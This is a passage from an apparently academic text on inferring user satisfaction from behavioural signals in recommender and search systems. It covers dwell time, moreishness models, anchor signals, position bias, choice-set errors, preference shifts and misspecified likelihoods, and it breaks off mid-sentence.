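Changes to a product can also alter what behaviour means. Search engineers have long counted a stay of more than 30 seconds on a page as a sign of satisfaction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, argue that this sign is unreliable when the search engine shows an AI overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results. A searcher may read a result at length because the overview failed to answer the question, or because a good overview made them curious about something related.

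Users rated the overview from one to five in two datasets. The first comes from a laboratory study in which 31 participants carried out search tasks and rated the overview after each of 554 queries. The second comes from the logs of a commercial search engine, where a pop-up questionnaire collected ratings for 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users. Both datasets record how long the overview and the results were in view, which results the user opened and for how long, and what the user searched for next.

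In the team's own system, STaRS, a language model reads the query, the overview, each recorded action and the text of the results the user saw or clicked. The model interprets the actions one at a time, marks each as positive, negative or neutral evidence, and then predicts a rating. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

| Method | Laboratory | Search logs |
|---|---|---|
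| Fixed rule using clicks and new queries | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Fixed rule using dwell time | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Best language model judging the overview without behaviour | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Best conventional model trained on behaviour | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| STaRS | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The fixed rules did worse than a language model given no behavioural data. Behavioural data was still useful, since withholding it from an untrained version of STaRS lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory and from 0.41 to 0.35 on the logs.

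One case from the logs shows why satisfaction is hard to infer from behaviour. A user searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview in view for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for a two-column poster and colour scheme. A version of STaRS with less training in interpreting individual actions treated the long look as a sign that the overview was comprehensive, and the new query as a sign that it was not what the user wanted. The full version treated the long look as a sign that the overview was wordy, and the new query as a sign that the user had adopted the suggested layout. The user's feedback was consistent with the full version's interpretation, since they had ticked "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted".

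The results are stronger evidence that fixed rules predict badly here than that the signals have changed their meaning. Wang and colleagues did not test the same rules on ordinary results, where the rules might also have scored only 0.2 or 0.3. With retraining alone, one conventional model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), reached 0.41 on the logs using numerical summaries of the same actions plus a quality score for the overview. STaRS did no better before it was trained on the platform's ratings. Even after that training, it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and its predictions are off by an average of 1.1 points on the five-point scale.

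Satisfaction also depends on what the user is judging. Someone who finds the answer in the third result may be happy with the search but unhappy with the overview. A platform that applies one dwell-time rule to both would misjudge one of them.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

More context can resolve an ambiguous click, but it helps less when people do things they don't want to do. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such users to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may make matters worse by treating the empty bowl as a request for more.

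Their model gives each user two selves. The user sees a stream of items, and whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. The reflective self can end the session only when the impulsive self isn't hooked. It also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place, and it takes its own weakness into account. Four quantities describe the situation:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
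- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- $q$, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$, the moreishness, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each item brings a net value of $\bar v - W$. After that, the session drags on for as long as each item hooks the impulsive self. This adds an average of $p/(1-p)$ items, which bring nothing and cost $W$ each. The expected session length $T$ and net value $S$ are therefore

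$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression is negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$, and a platform starts with content that has a span of 0.8 and no moreishness. It then tries two changes.

| | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
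| Original content | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Content with a longer span | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from five items to nine, but one nearly doubles the value of a visit and the other removes most of it. A platform that tracks only average session length can't tell the two changes apart.

As the platform makes the content more moreish, sessions grow longer, reaching ten items when $p$ is about 0.83. At that point a visit has no net value to the user, and any further increase makes the user quit. In the platform's data, engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that, when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user no net value.

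But moreishness isn't always harmful. Content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable for the reflective self, in which case engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge. Longer sessions can also be worse for users even when impulse plays no part. Suppose one set of instructional videos solves a problem in two videos on average, with a value of 3 each, and another takes six, with a value of 1.5 each. With $W$ still at 1 and no moreishness, the net value is 4 for the short set and 3 for the long one. The paper proves that if the content with the longest sessions differs from the content that is best for users, it is either more moreish, or longer in span and lower in value.

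The same question arises about individual sessions on a platform whose content is fixed. When $p$ and $q$ are equal, the reflective self wants on average half of any extra items in a session, so each extra item adds $\bar v/2 - W$ to the session's net value on average. Longer sessions are better only if $\bar v$ is more than twice $W$. With $\bar v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and both probabilities at 0.4, a visit is worth making on average, but the net value is 0.5 for a one-item session and 0 for a three-item session, and a four-item session leaves the user worse off. If $p$ exceeds $q$, sessions beyond some length always get worse as they get longer, and if $q$ exceeds $p$, they eventually get better.

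These results depend on treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. That is a value judgement, but an easy one to accept when satisfaction means the user's own verdict on the experience. The model also leaves out habit. It assumes the reflective self decides whether to open an app, but when someone opens one without thinking, the impulsive self has made that decision.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users can only stay, leave or keep away. Shirali asks whether users could instead teach the system to show them better things. In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long the engagement lasts. The system tries to maximise total engagement, and uses each acceptance or refusal to update its estimate of the user's type.

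Shirali's example is a listener who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the listener stays for ten songs when accepting the singer and four when accepting calm music. If the listener always accepts both, the system gets more engagement by playing the singer. Calm music becomes the more engaging choice only if the listener accepts the singer less than 40% of the time. Each refusal gives up something enjoyable now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only if the listener plans far enough ahead.

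The main result is that users who plan further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the system towards their interests, while the system steers other users towards its own objective. This horizon can be long, and it depends on other users, because people who really want the tempting content make it harder for the system to tell the listener apart from them. Letting users signal disinterest through a small effort, such as an extra click that brings no benefit, shortens the horizon substantially.

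The paper makes strong assumptions, namely that interests stay fixed during a session, that users commit to a strategy, and that the system knows the strategies and responds optimally. Its analysis of who can steer the system also considers only two kinds of item, one of which is more tempting to everybody. For a satisfaction model, the exact horizon matters less than the reason the listener turns down songs he would have enjoyed, which is to influence what comes next. A response model that treats every skip as dislike would be wrong about him, and a model fitted under one recommender might not hold under another that users have learned to steer differently.

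### Fixing the meaning of one signal

A platform may be unsure what a click or a long stay means but fairly sure what some rarer action means, such as reporting a post. Milli and colleagues use one such action as an anchor signal and infer what the other actions mean from how often they occur alongside it.

In the simplest case, only dissatisfied users take the anchor action $A$, and they take it at the same rate $r$ whatever else they do. Let $B$ be another behaviour, such as a retweet, and let $s$ be 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. The anchor rate among people who retweet is then $r\,P(s=0 \mid B)$, and the rate among everybody is $r\,P(s=0)$. Dividing one by the other removes $r$:

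$$P(s=0 \mid B) = P(s=0)\,\frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A)}$$

Both anchor rates come from the logs. Suppose that users take the anchor action on 1% of all items but on only 0.2% of the items they retweet, and that half of all items are unsatisfying. Then 10% of retweeted items are unsatisfying, so a retweet implies a 90% chance of satisfaction. Milli and colleagues assumed that the overall share of unsatisfying items, $P(s=0)$, is one half. A different share would rescale the results without changing their order.

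They tried this on three days of Twitter notifications that recommended tweets to millions of users. They used the "See less often" button as the anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. In the simple version, most of the results were impossible. For example, the estimated probability that a user valued a notification they had clicked was −1.19. By the formula above, this means that people who clicked pressed the button about 4.4 times as often as average. This happened because people tend to open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, not because clicking made them unhappy.

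The remedy was a more realistic Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which. One version recorded only that some actions require others, since a user has to open a tweet before replying to it. The final version also let clicking and opening affect the chance of pressing the button. The estimated probability that the user valued the notification, with negative values set to zero, changed a great deal:

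| Behaviour | Simple version | Required actions only | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stay over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The final ranking is plausible, and the model captured some subtle distinctions. A long period of activity in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (0.91), but not if the user was already in the app when they clicked (0.64).

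Adding two arrows to the model's diagram changed a stay of more than 20 seconds from evidence against satisfaction to almost conclusive evidence for it. Milli and colleagues preferred the final version because its results matched what they expected of each behaviour. That is a reasonable way to catch a bad model, but it gives little assurance about the cases where behaviour is most likely to mislead, because expectations may be wrong there too. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers, which would be a more independent test.

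The final version also requires estimates of how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. The team made these estimates by comparing notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users click on 4% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones, those assumptions imply click rates of 16% for valued notifications and 4% for the rest. If users instead value a tenth of the random ones, the rates are 17.5% and 2.5%. Milli and colleagues call the method a rough heuristic, and warn that a system trained to get clicks may raise the click rate without raising the value to users.

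An error in the anchor spreads to every other signal, and the harm depends on whether the error is the same everywhere. Suppose satisfied users make a fifth of all presses by accident, but the model sets their share to zero. In the simple version of the model, a behaviour that implies a 90% chance of satisfaction would appear to imply 74%, and one that implies 10% would appear to imply 26%. The estimates move towards the middle but stay in the same order.

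Now suppose that nobody presses the button by accident, but dissatisfied users press it on 2% of political notifications and only 1% of sports notifications, because politics annoys them more. If politics dissatisfies 40% of recipients and sport 60%, the press rates are 0.8% for politics and 0.6% for sport. If the two are equally common, the model infers that politics dissatisfies 57% of recipients and sport 43%, which is the wrong way round. All the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the error isn't apparent.

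The best anchors are probably deliberate actions with no appeal of their own, because the reflective self is more likely to control them. Milli and colleagues advise caution about using favourites as a positive anchor, since people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Even "See less often" can mislead. Shirali's listener might press such a button on a song he loves to keep it out of his working day, and the model would record that he did not value it.

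### What behaviour alone cannot settle

A richer model that includes impulses, strategy and mistakes can still fail to reveal what people want and how they fall short of it, even when fitted to a lot of behaviour. The two-selves model shows why. A session's length depends on how long the reflective self stays interested and how long the impulsive self then continues, and the two durations enter the total in the same way. Swapping $p$ and $q$ therefore leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. For example, with $\bar v = 4$ and $W = 1$, users with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$ view six items per session on average, as do users with $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$, but the first group gets a net value of 14 and the second gets 2.

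Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a much more general argument in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person as a combination of preferences and a planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. Observers see only the actions, and many combinations produce the same ones. In the Boltzmann formula, for example, reversing the sign of $\beta$ and of every $s_i$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reader who usually clicks on gossip may like it and usually choose what they like, dislike it and usually choose what they dislike, or have no preferences and click by reflex.

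Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. Any explanation that reproduces a person's behaviour must contain at least enough information to describe that behaviour. Absurd explanations, such as that the person acts purely on reflex or consistently against their own preferences, add almost nothing to that minimum. A realistic explanation needs much more information because it must specify both human preferences and human biases, so choosing the simplest explanation may mean rejecting the true one. More data wouldn't help either, since the argument holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

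This means that preferences can't be learned from behaviour without some assumptions about how people choose. It doesn't establish how much one has to assume, and a recommender may need to assume fairly little. Platforms already assume that their users don't consistently choose what they hate, which fixes the sign of $\beta$. It is harder to separate explanations that are all believable, as in the example of the two groups with six-item sessions.

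Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, the most direct of which is to ask people how many items they had wanted to see. The group with the longer span will say five on average, and the other group two. The extra items they saw, one in the first group and four in the second, measure the moreishness. A platform could also ask how satisfied people were after sessions of different lengths. If ratings rise with length and then fall, its content is probably valuable but hard to put down. These surveys also suffer from low response and unclear answers, but they are less demanding than surveys that supply labels for a satisfaction model, because the platform needs only a few numbers from them for each broad kind of content. It can then use those numbers to interpret its plentiful behavioural data better.

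Experiments can provide similar information without relying on anyone to answer questions. If a platform inserts a suggested break into the feed, users who still want more will carry on, and many of those who are merely hooked will leave, so a high rate of departures just after breaks suggests moreishness. Autoplay has the opposite effect. If switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. The number of visits also helps, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to come. If a change lengthens sessions but drives some people away, that suggests the extra time comes from moreishness rather than satisfaction, which is less likely if the change also attracts more people.

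Each of these methods rests on its own assumption. A break might irritate people who were enjoying themselves, and people may visit out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a designer needs some intuition about what a feature does to users, because the data alone don't provide it. But these assumptions are narrower than the claim that people choose what they value, and they can fail independently. Irritation at breaks, for example, has no obvious connection with who answers surveys. If gossip looks moreish on both measures, that conclusion is mistaken only if two unrelated assumptions are wrong in the same direction. If the measures disagree, at least one assumption is false, and the platform learns this before building a ranking on it.

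## How past recommendations distort the data

People can click, watch or rate only what a recommender shows them, and they click more on items near the top of the screen. The data for training a new satisfaction model therefore depends on the logging policy, which is the earlier recommender that chose the items and their order. If that recommender never showed a video, researchers can't tell from the logs whether users would have liked it. If it always put the video at the bottom of the page, a simple count of clicks understates the video's appeal.

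### Separating appeal from position

Many companies correct for position with an additive two-tower model, which Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse in detail. It consists of two neural networks. The relevance tower scores an item from its features, and the bias tower scores the position in which the item appeared. For item $d$ at rank $k$ and query $q$ (in a recommender, the user and context), the probability of a click is

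$$P(\text{click} \mid q, d, k) = \sigma(\theta_k + \gamma_{q,d}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the effect of position and $\gamma_{q,d}$ is the item's appeal. Their sum is the log-odds of a click, so the model assumes that a given position changes the log-odds by the same amount for every item. The platform trains both towers but ranks items by $\gamma$ alone. Even a perfectly estimated $\gamma$ measures how much an item attracts clicks, which may differ from how much it satisfies people.

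The logs may not contain enough information to separate a video's appeal from the effect of its position. Suppose one video always appears first and 50% of users click on it, while another always appears second and 27% click. The log-odds are 0 and −1. The videos could be equally appealing, with second place lowering the log-odds by 1, or position could have no effect and the second video could be less appealing. Any mixture of the two explanations fits equally well. Swapping the videos on some pages would show how much of the difference is due to position. If the click rate for the first video falls to 27% when it moves to second place, position explains the whole difference.

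The platform can compare all positions without swapping every pair. If some items appear in both first and second place, and others in both second and third, the comparisons link all three positions. Similar items can replace identical ones if their features overlap between positions and small differences in features don't cause large jumps in estimated appeal. But overlap becomes rarer as engineers add features, because fewer items are alike in every respect. Other influences on clicks increase the number of combinations that have to be linked. For example, five positions, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations.

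### When the logging policy biases the estimates

Earlier studies had reported a puzzling pattern, in which two-tower models ranked worse when they learned from the clicks of better search engines. Hager and colleagues explain it by looking at how the logging policy enters the training process. Let $\pi(d,k \mid q)$ be the probability that the policy shows item $d$ at rank $k$, and let $\epsilon(q,d,k)$ be the model's error, the true click probability minus the predicted one. Training stops improving the fit when the derivatives of the loss are zero, which requires

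$$\sum_k \pi(d,k \mid q)\,\epsilon(q,d,k) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_q P(q)\sum_d \pi(d,k \mid q)\,\epsilon(q,d,k) = 0$$

The first condition applies to each item and the second to each rank. If the model is well specified, some setting of its parameters makes every error zero and so satisfies both conditions under any logging policy. If the data also identifies the parameters, no other setting satisfies them, so with enough data the logging policy does not affect the estimates.

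A misspecified model can't make every error zero, so training balances positive errors against negative ones, giving more weight to items the recommendation policy showed more often. Changing the policy therefore moves the pseudo-true parameter. The bias grows when the errors correlate with position, for example when the model underestimates satisfaction with items that the old system put at the top.

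A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every page contains one strong video and one weak one. The old recommender could tell them apart, but the new model lacks the necessary feature and gives both the same $\gamma$. In first place, 73% of users click on the strong video and 27% on the weak one. Second place lowers the log-odds by 1 for both, which reduces the rates to 50% and 12%. The model's estimate of the position effect depends on how often the strong video came first:

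| Strong video in first place | Clicks in first place | Clicks in second place | Estimated effect of second place (true effect −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pages | 68% | 16% | −2.45 |
| 50% (random order) | 50% | 31% | −0.80 |
| 10% of pages | 32% | 46% | +0.62 |

With a good recommender, the model attributes to position the clicks that the weak video lost because it was less appealing. This error also distorts the model's predictions for other videos. Suppose a rare video that the model can identify has only ever appeared second, where 27% of users clicked on it. In first place, 50% would click on it, but the model predicts 81% and ranks it above the strong video.

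Hager and colleagues tested the theory by simulating clicks on results for 31,531 queries from the Bing search engine. They used a million training sessions and up to 25 documents per query. The simulated search engine sometimes showed documents in random order and otherwise used a fixed ranking. Being in second place lowered a document's log-odds of a click by 0.69, and being in tenth place lowered them by 2.30.

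Three well-specified models recovered the true position effects. Two of them, which scored documents from their features, did so even when the ranking never varied. The third, which had a separate parameter for every pair of query and document, needed some random rankings. The team then created misspecification in three ways. They fitted a linear model to nonlinear preferences, gave the model only 100 of the 136 features that the logging policy used, and had the logging policy sort documents by experts' relevance labels, which the features can't fully predict. In all three cases, the bias grew as the rankings became less random. A small bias remained even when every ranking was random, as in the middle row of the table.

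The experiment with expert labels also partly explains the original puzzle. Some earlier simulations had used those labels to imitate a good search engine, which gave the logging policy information that the new model could never have. When Hager and colleagues replaced the labels with the predictions of a trained network, ranking quality declined much less. The same problem can still occur on real platforms, for instance if an old ranking followed business rules that nobody recorded.

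The simulated users always responded to position as the two-tower model assumes, so the model was misspecified only in how it represented the appeal of documents. Real users may also violate the assumption about position, because they trust a search engine's first result or because neighbouring items affect their choice. The derivation covers such errors, but the simulations don't measure how much damage they do.

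The best remedy is to correct the model. Where that isn't possible, Hager and colleagues propose weighting each observation by $1/\pi(d,k \mid q)$. This is inverse propensity weighting again, but the propensity is now the chance that an item appeared in a given position rather than the chance that a user answered a survey. In the example, the weights would change the estimate from −2.45 to −0.80, which is what random ordering would have produced. They can't bring it to −1 because the model still doesn't distinguish between the two videos.

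In the simulations, weighting made the estimates the same at every level of randomness above zero. It had no effect when the ranking never varied, because weighting can't supply data on an item in positions where it never appeared. The team calculated propensities by counting how often each document appeared at each rank. This is harder on a real platform, where many combinations of document and rank occur once or never. The team presents the method mainly as confirmation that they found the right mechanism.

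### Items the user never saw

A two-tower model scores each item separately. The logistic choice model compares the chosen item with the alternatives, so it requires data on what the alternatives were. Suppose a page lists ten equally satisfying videos, but 90% of users look only at the first three and the rest look at all ten. Everyone chooses at random from what they see. Each of the first three videos gets 31% of the clicks, and each of the other seven gets 1%. If the model assumes that everyone considered all ten, it counts the other seven as rejected, mostly by people who never saw them. With the consistency parameter $\beta$ set to 1, it estimates that the first three are better by $\ln 31$, or 3.4 stars on a five-star scale.

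*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of error with simulated robots. A robot watches a simulated person choose a route across a grid and infers how much the person minds lava and delay. The inference depends on which other routes the robot assumes the person could have chosen. The researchers drew the person's options and the robot's assumed list at random, 24 times for each type of mismatch between them. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true options, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 2.

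| The robot's assumed list | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the options did not change the robot's behaviour. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's options with the robot's list reverses the sign of the regret. In the last row, a few very large regrets raised the average, and the largest was 24.7.

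The rows with added options correspond to a case where the user saw only three of the ten videos in a list. If the best video for that user was among the three, the user would have chosen it from the full list anyway, so the system correctly infers that it beats the other seven. If the best video was among the seven unseen ones, the system wrongly concludes that the user turned it down.

The worst errors occur when the user chooses the worst option on the list that the system assumes they saw. For example, the system might assume that a user saw ten listed videos when they saw only one of them, plus two in a promotional panel that the platform doesn't log. All three are poor, and the user picks the listed one because it is the least bad. If that video is the worst of the ten, the system infers that the user likes whatever makes it bad, which is the opposite of the truth.

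Freedman and colleagues suggest making the assumed list too long rather than too short, because this makes the disastrous mismatch less likely. The advice suits a robot that learns from one demonstration better than a platform that learns from millions of clicks, where the same low-ranked items are wrongly counted as rejected again and again. A list that is too long also gives no obvious sign of error, whereas one that is too short gives a sign whenever someone chooses an item that isn't on it. Platforms can reduce the problem by recording which items appeared on screen, although people overlook visible items too.

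Even with complete records, ratings would be biased because users choose with knowledge that the platform lacks. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, show that a top-ranked item attracts people who don't especially like it, while a lower-ranked one attracts only its enthusiasts. Suppose film A deserves 3.2 stars and film B 3.0, and each has a subject that adds a star for half of all viewers, independently. Viewers who know these values will choose B only if they like its subject but not A's. B then averages 4.0 stars and A about 3.9, so the worse film looks better. A platform that ranks by average rating will promote B until its ratings fall, and will never settle on the right order. In Schmit and Riquelme's model, the loss per user does not shrink to zero even with unlimited data. They suggest asking users how an item compared with their expectations,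 which would remove the part of the preference that users already knew about, but they did not test whether people can answer this reliably.

Retraining on such data can make the distortion worse. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated communities of 100 users whose recommenders learned from behaviour that earlier recommendations had influenced. Users' behaviour became more alike without a corresponding gain in how much they valued the items. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) varied how often a group of items appeared and how popular the competing items were. Either can change the preferences a choice model infers, so it matters which alternatives users saw as well as how many.

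### Users who change

The distortions described so far affect the data but leave each user's preferences unchanged. Recommendations can also change how users respond. A person who enjoys dance videos may tire of them after twenty in a row. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) call this overexposure in *CIRS* and looked for it in a week of Kuaishou data from 7,176 users and 34.2 million views. Users watched a smaller share of a video and spent less time in its comments section when they had recently seen more videos with the same tag.

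The team treats this as proof that repetition reduces satisfaction, but the causation could also run the other way. Someone who skips quickly gets through more videos in an hour, so they see more with the same tag. A person who watches fifty such videos in an hour can average at most 72 seconds on each. Overexposure is still plausible, since the average share watched also fell as the gap between similar videos shortened, but quick skipping would shorten those gaps too.

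Their model divides the user's underlying interest $\hat y$ by a factor that grows with recent repetition:

$$\hat s = \frac{\hat y}{1 + e_t}, \qquad e_t = \alpha_u\,\beta_i \sum_{l} \exp\!\left(-\frac{t - t_l}{\tau}\,\text{dist}(i, i_l)\right)$$

The sum covers the videos $i_l$ that the user saw earlier in the session, at times $t_l$. The parameter $\alpha_u$ is the user's sensitivity to repetition, $\beta_i$ (unrelated to the consistency parameter) is how quickly the item becomes tiresome, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the effect fades. If three very similar videos each add 0.2 to $e_t$, an interest of 0.8 yields an estimated satisfaction of 0.5. A model without this term, trained on the logs of a repetitive recommender, would estimate the user's interest as 0.5. It would then underestimate the user's satisfaction with a dance video after a break and overestimate it for the twentieth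 in a row.

The correction is also flawed. In the Kuaishou test, the distance between two videos depends on how their tags differ, so it is zero when the tags are identical. The exponential then equals 1 however much time has passed, so the effect of repetition never fades during the session.

Gao and colleagues evaluated recommenders in a simulator built from real Kuaishou data, in which nearly every user had watched every video. They added a rule that users get bored and leave when recommendations become too similar. A recommender with an overexposure term achieved more total satisfaction than the same system without it, but its advantage over simpler methods disappeared when the simulated users were very sensitive to repetition. Because boredom was built into the simulator, the results show that the system can learn to avoid repetition when it is harmful, but not how harmful repetition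 is to real users.

Over longer periods, recommendations may also change what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating such changes before a platform launches a new recommender. Their model estimates a user's current preferences from past recommendations and choices, then predicts the next choice using an assumed model of how people choose. Since the platform can observe choices, it can train the whole model on them. The trained model then simulates how users' preferences would change under the new recommender.

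The team tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They compared the estimates with those of an oracle, a calculation that used the exact rules by which preferences evolve. The estimates were nearly as good as the oracle's, both when the assumed choice model was correct and when it was somewhat wrong about how consistently users choose. Greater misspecification made both the estimates and the predicted choices less accurate. The error in predicted choices is useful because a real platform can measure it.

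The test of this robustness was fairly easy. The misspecified choice model had the right form and was wrong only in its values of $\beta$, which is a milder error than misunderstanding what a click means. The training data also came from recommenders that chose much of their content at random, and according to later work by Hager and colleagues, misspecification does the least damage under those conditions, at least in two-tower models. Logs from a strong recommender with little variety would be a harder test.

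The same simulation illustrates a problem that an accurate satisfaction model doesn't solve. One recommender optimised long-term engagement. The objective of another also rewarded content that users would have valued with their initial preferences, or with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Total value of the content users chose | Engagement only | With the added terms |
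|---|---|---|
| By users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender moved people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. They were better off judged by their current preferences, but the same content would have had almost no value judged by their original ones. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to include an incentive to shift preferences, and that incentive may be weaker on real platforms.

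The learned model also understated the problem. For a recommender trained on engagement alone inside the learned simulation, the model estimated that the three scores summed to 7.17, but the true sum was 3.36. For the recommender with the added terms, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, but its errors favoured the recommender that had changed people more.

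### What random recommendations reveal

Many of these problems are easier to solve if a platform sometimes randomizes its recommendations. In the example with the strong and weak videos, the platform could swap them on a small share of pages and compare each video's click rate in the two positions. The strong video's click rate falls from 73% in first place to 50% in second, and the weak one's falls from 27% to 12%. Both drops lower the log-odds by 1, so the platform finds the true position effect without the missing feature. The platform could also randomly vary the number of similar videos in a session to test whether repetition makes people lose interest or whether people who skip quickly see more repetition.

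Data from random recommendations also makes weighting more efficient, because the weights vary less. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) calculates it for the Open Bandit data, public logs from an online fashion retailer. It was 100% of the actual sample size for data from uniformly random recommendations, but only 5.17% for data from an adaptive recommender.

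Recommending videos at random gives some users worse recommendations. Suppose a platform makes a million recommendations a day and chooses 1% of them at random. If random videos satisfy 30% of viewers and the usual ones 60%, about 3,000 fewer viewings a day will be satisfying, which lowers the overall rate by 0.3 percentage points. The platform gets 10,000 random observations a day, enough to estimate an average click rate to within about a point. Survey answers accumulate far more slowly. If every random recommendation came with a survey and 2% of users replied, the platform would get 200 answers a day. The average of those answers would have a standard error of about three points, and the error for any one kind of video would be much larger.

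Swapping neighbouring items is a smaller change, but it is enough to link all the positions on a page. Users lose little because neighbours usually have similar scores. But swaps provide no information about items that the recommender never lists. Some experiments are impossible. Schmit and Riquelme point out that a platform can't force people to stay at a particular hotel, and they suggest using small experiments to measure the bias before trying to remove it. Occasional random items also can't show how preferences would develop without personalised recommendations, because the rest of the feed continues to influence the user. Finding that out would require giving some people a random feed for a long time.

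The platform also has to record the position of each randomly inserted video and which video it replaced. *When Category Means Move* (2026) examines KuaiRand, a public dataset in which Kuaishou inserted random videos into ordinary recommendation lists. The dataset contains 893,793 views of random videos from 26,998 users but lacks both details, so it can't be used to separate the effect of a video from that of its position, or to measure what users gave up when a video was replaced. To compare the same people across categories, the paper includes only users who had repeatedly seen videos from several categories. They made up about half of the users in the ordinary data, and the results may not hold for the others.

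Randomisation also does not correct the response model. Even if a platform showed tutorials and cliffhangers entirely at random, a model that equates finishing with satisfaction would still prefer cliffhangers. Commercial tests can miss this error. Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, reports in *USD* (2025) that a method designed to correct exposure and click bias raised click-through rates by 35.4% and 14.5% in two parts of its homepage. Clicks would also rise if the new system had become better at finding items that tempt people and disappoint them. Surveying users about randomly chosen items would help to distinguish this from an increase in satisfaction, because the old recommender would not have influenced which items they judged.

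## Why a wrong model can be confident

More data makes a misspecified model's estimates more precise without making them right. Most methods of calculating uncertainty don't detect this because they assume the model family is correct.

### Where training settles

Training usually looks for the parameters that make the observed data most probable, an approach called maximum likelihood. If the family is misspecified, this leads to the pseudo-true parameter, which comes closest to the data as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $p_0(y)$ is the true probability of a behaviour $y$ and $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability under the model, the divergence is

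$$K(p_0, p_\theta) = \sum_y p_0(y)\,\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Lecture notes from Stanford explain in one line why training minimises it. Writing $E$ for an average over the true distribution,

$$E[\log p_\theta(y)] = E[\log p_0(y)] - K(p_0, p_\theta)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the value of $\theta$ with the highest average log-likelihood also has the smallest divergence. As data accumulates, the sample average approaches $E[\log p_\theta(y)]$, and the estimate approaches the pseudo-true parameter $\theta^*$.

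Suppose a model assumes that viewers finish all videos at the same rate. On the invented platform, viewers finish 50% of tutorials and 80% of cliffhangers. If half the views go to each, the model will estimate 65%, which is the best single rate but is wrong for both kinds of video.

The model that equates finishing with satisfaction is wrong about satisfaction, but its divergence is zero because it fits both completion rates exactly. The divergence measures only how well a model predicts what the platform records.

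A misspecified model can still give the right value. Hoff and Wakefield (2018), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, show that for a large class of models, the pseudo-true parameter reproduces certain population averages even if the rest of the model is wrong. For example, an analyst who fits a bell curve to star ratings will get the average rating right, although ratings from one to five can't follow a bell curve. If the platform needs only that average, the wrong shape doesn't harm the estimate, but it can still make the stated margin of error wrong.

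### Updating without a check

Bayesian methods give every parameter setting a probability instead of choosing one setting. They start with a prior distribution, multiply it by the likelihood of the data, and rescale the result into a posterior distribution. For any two settings,

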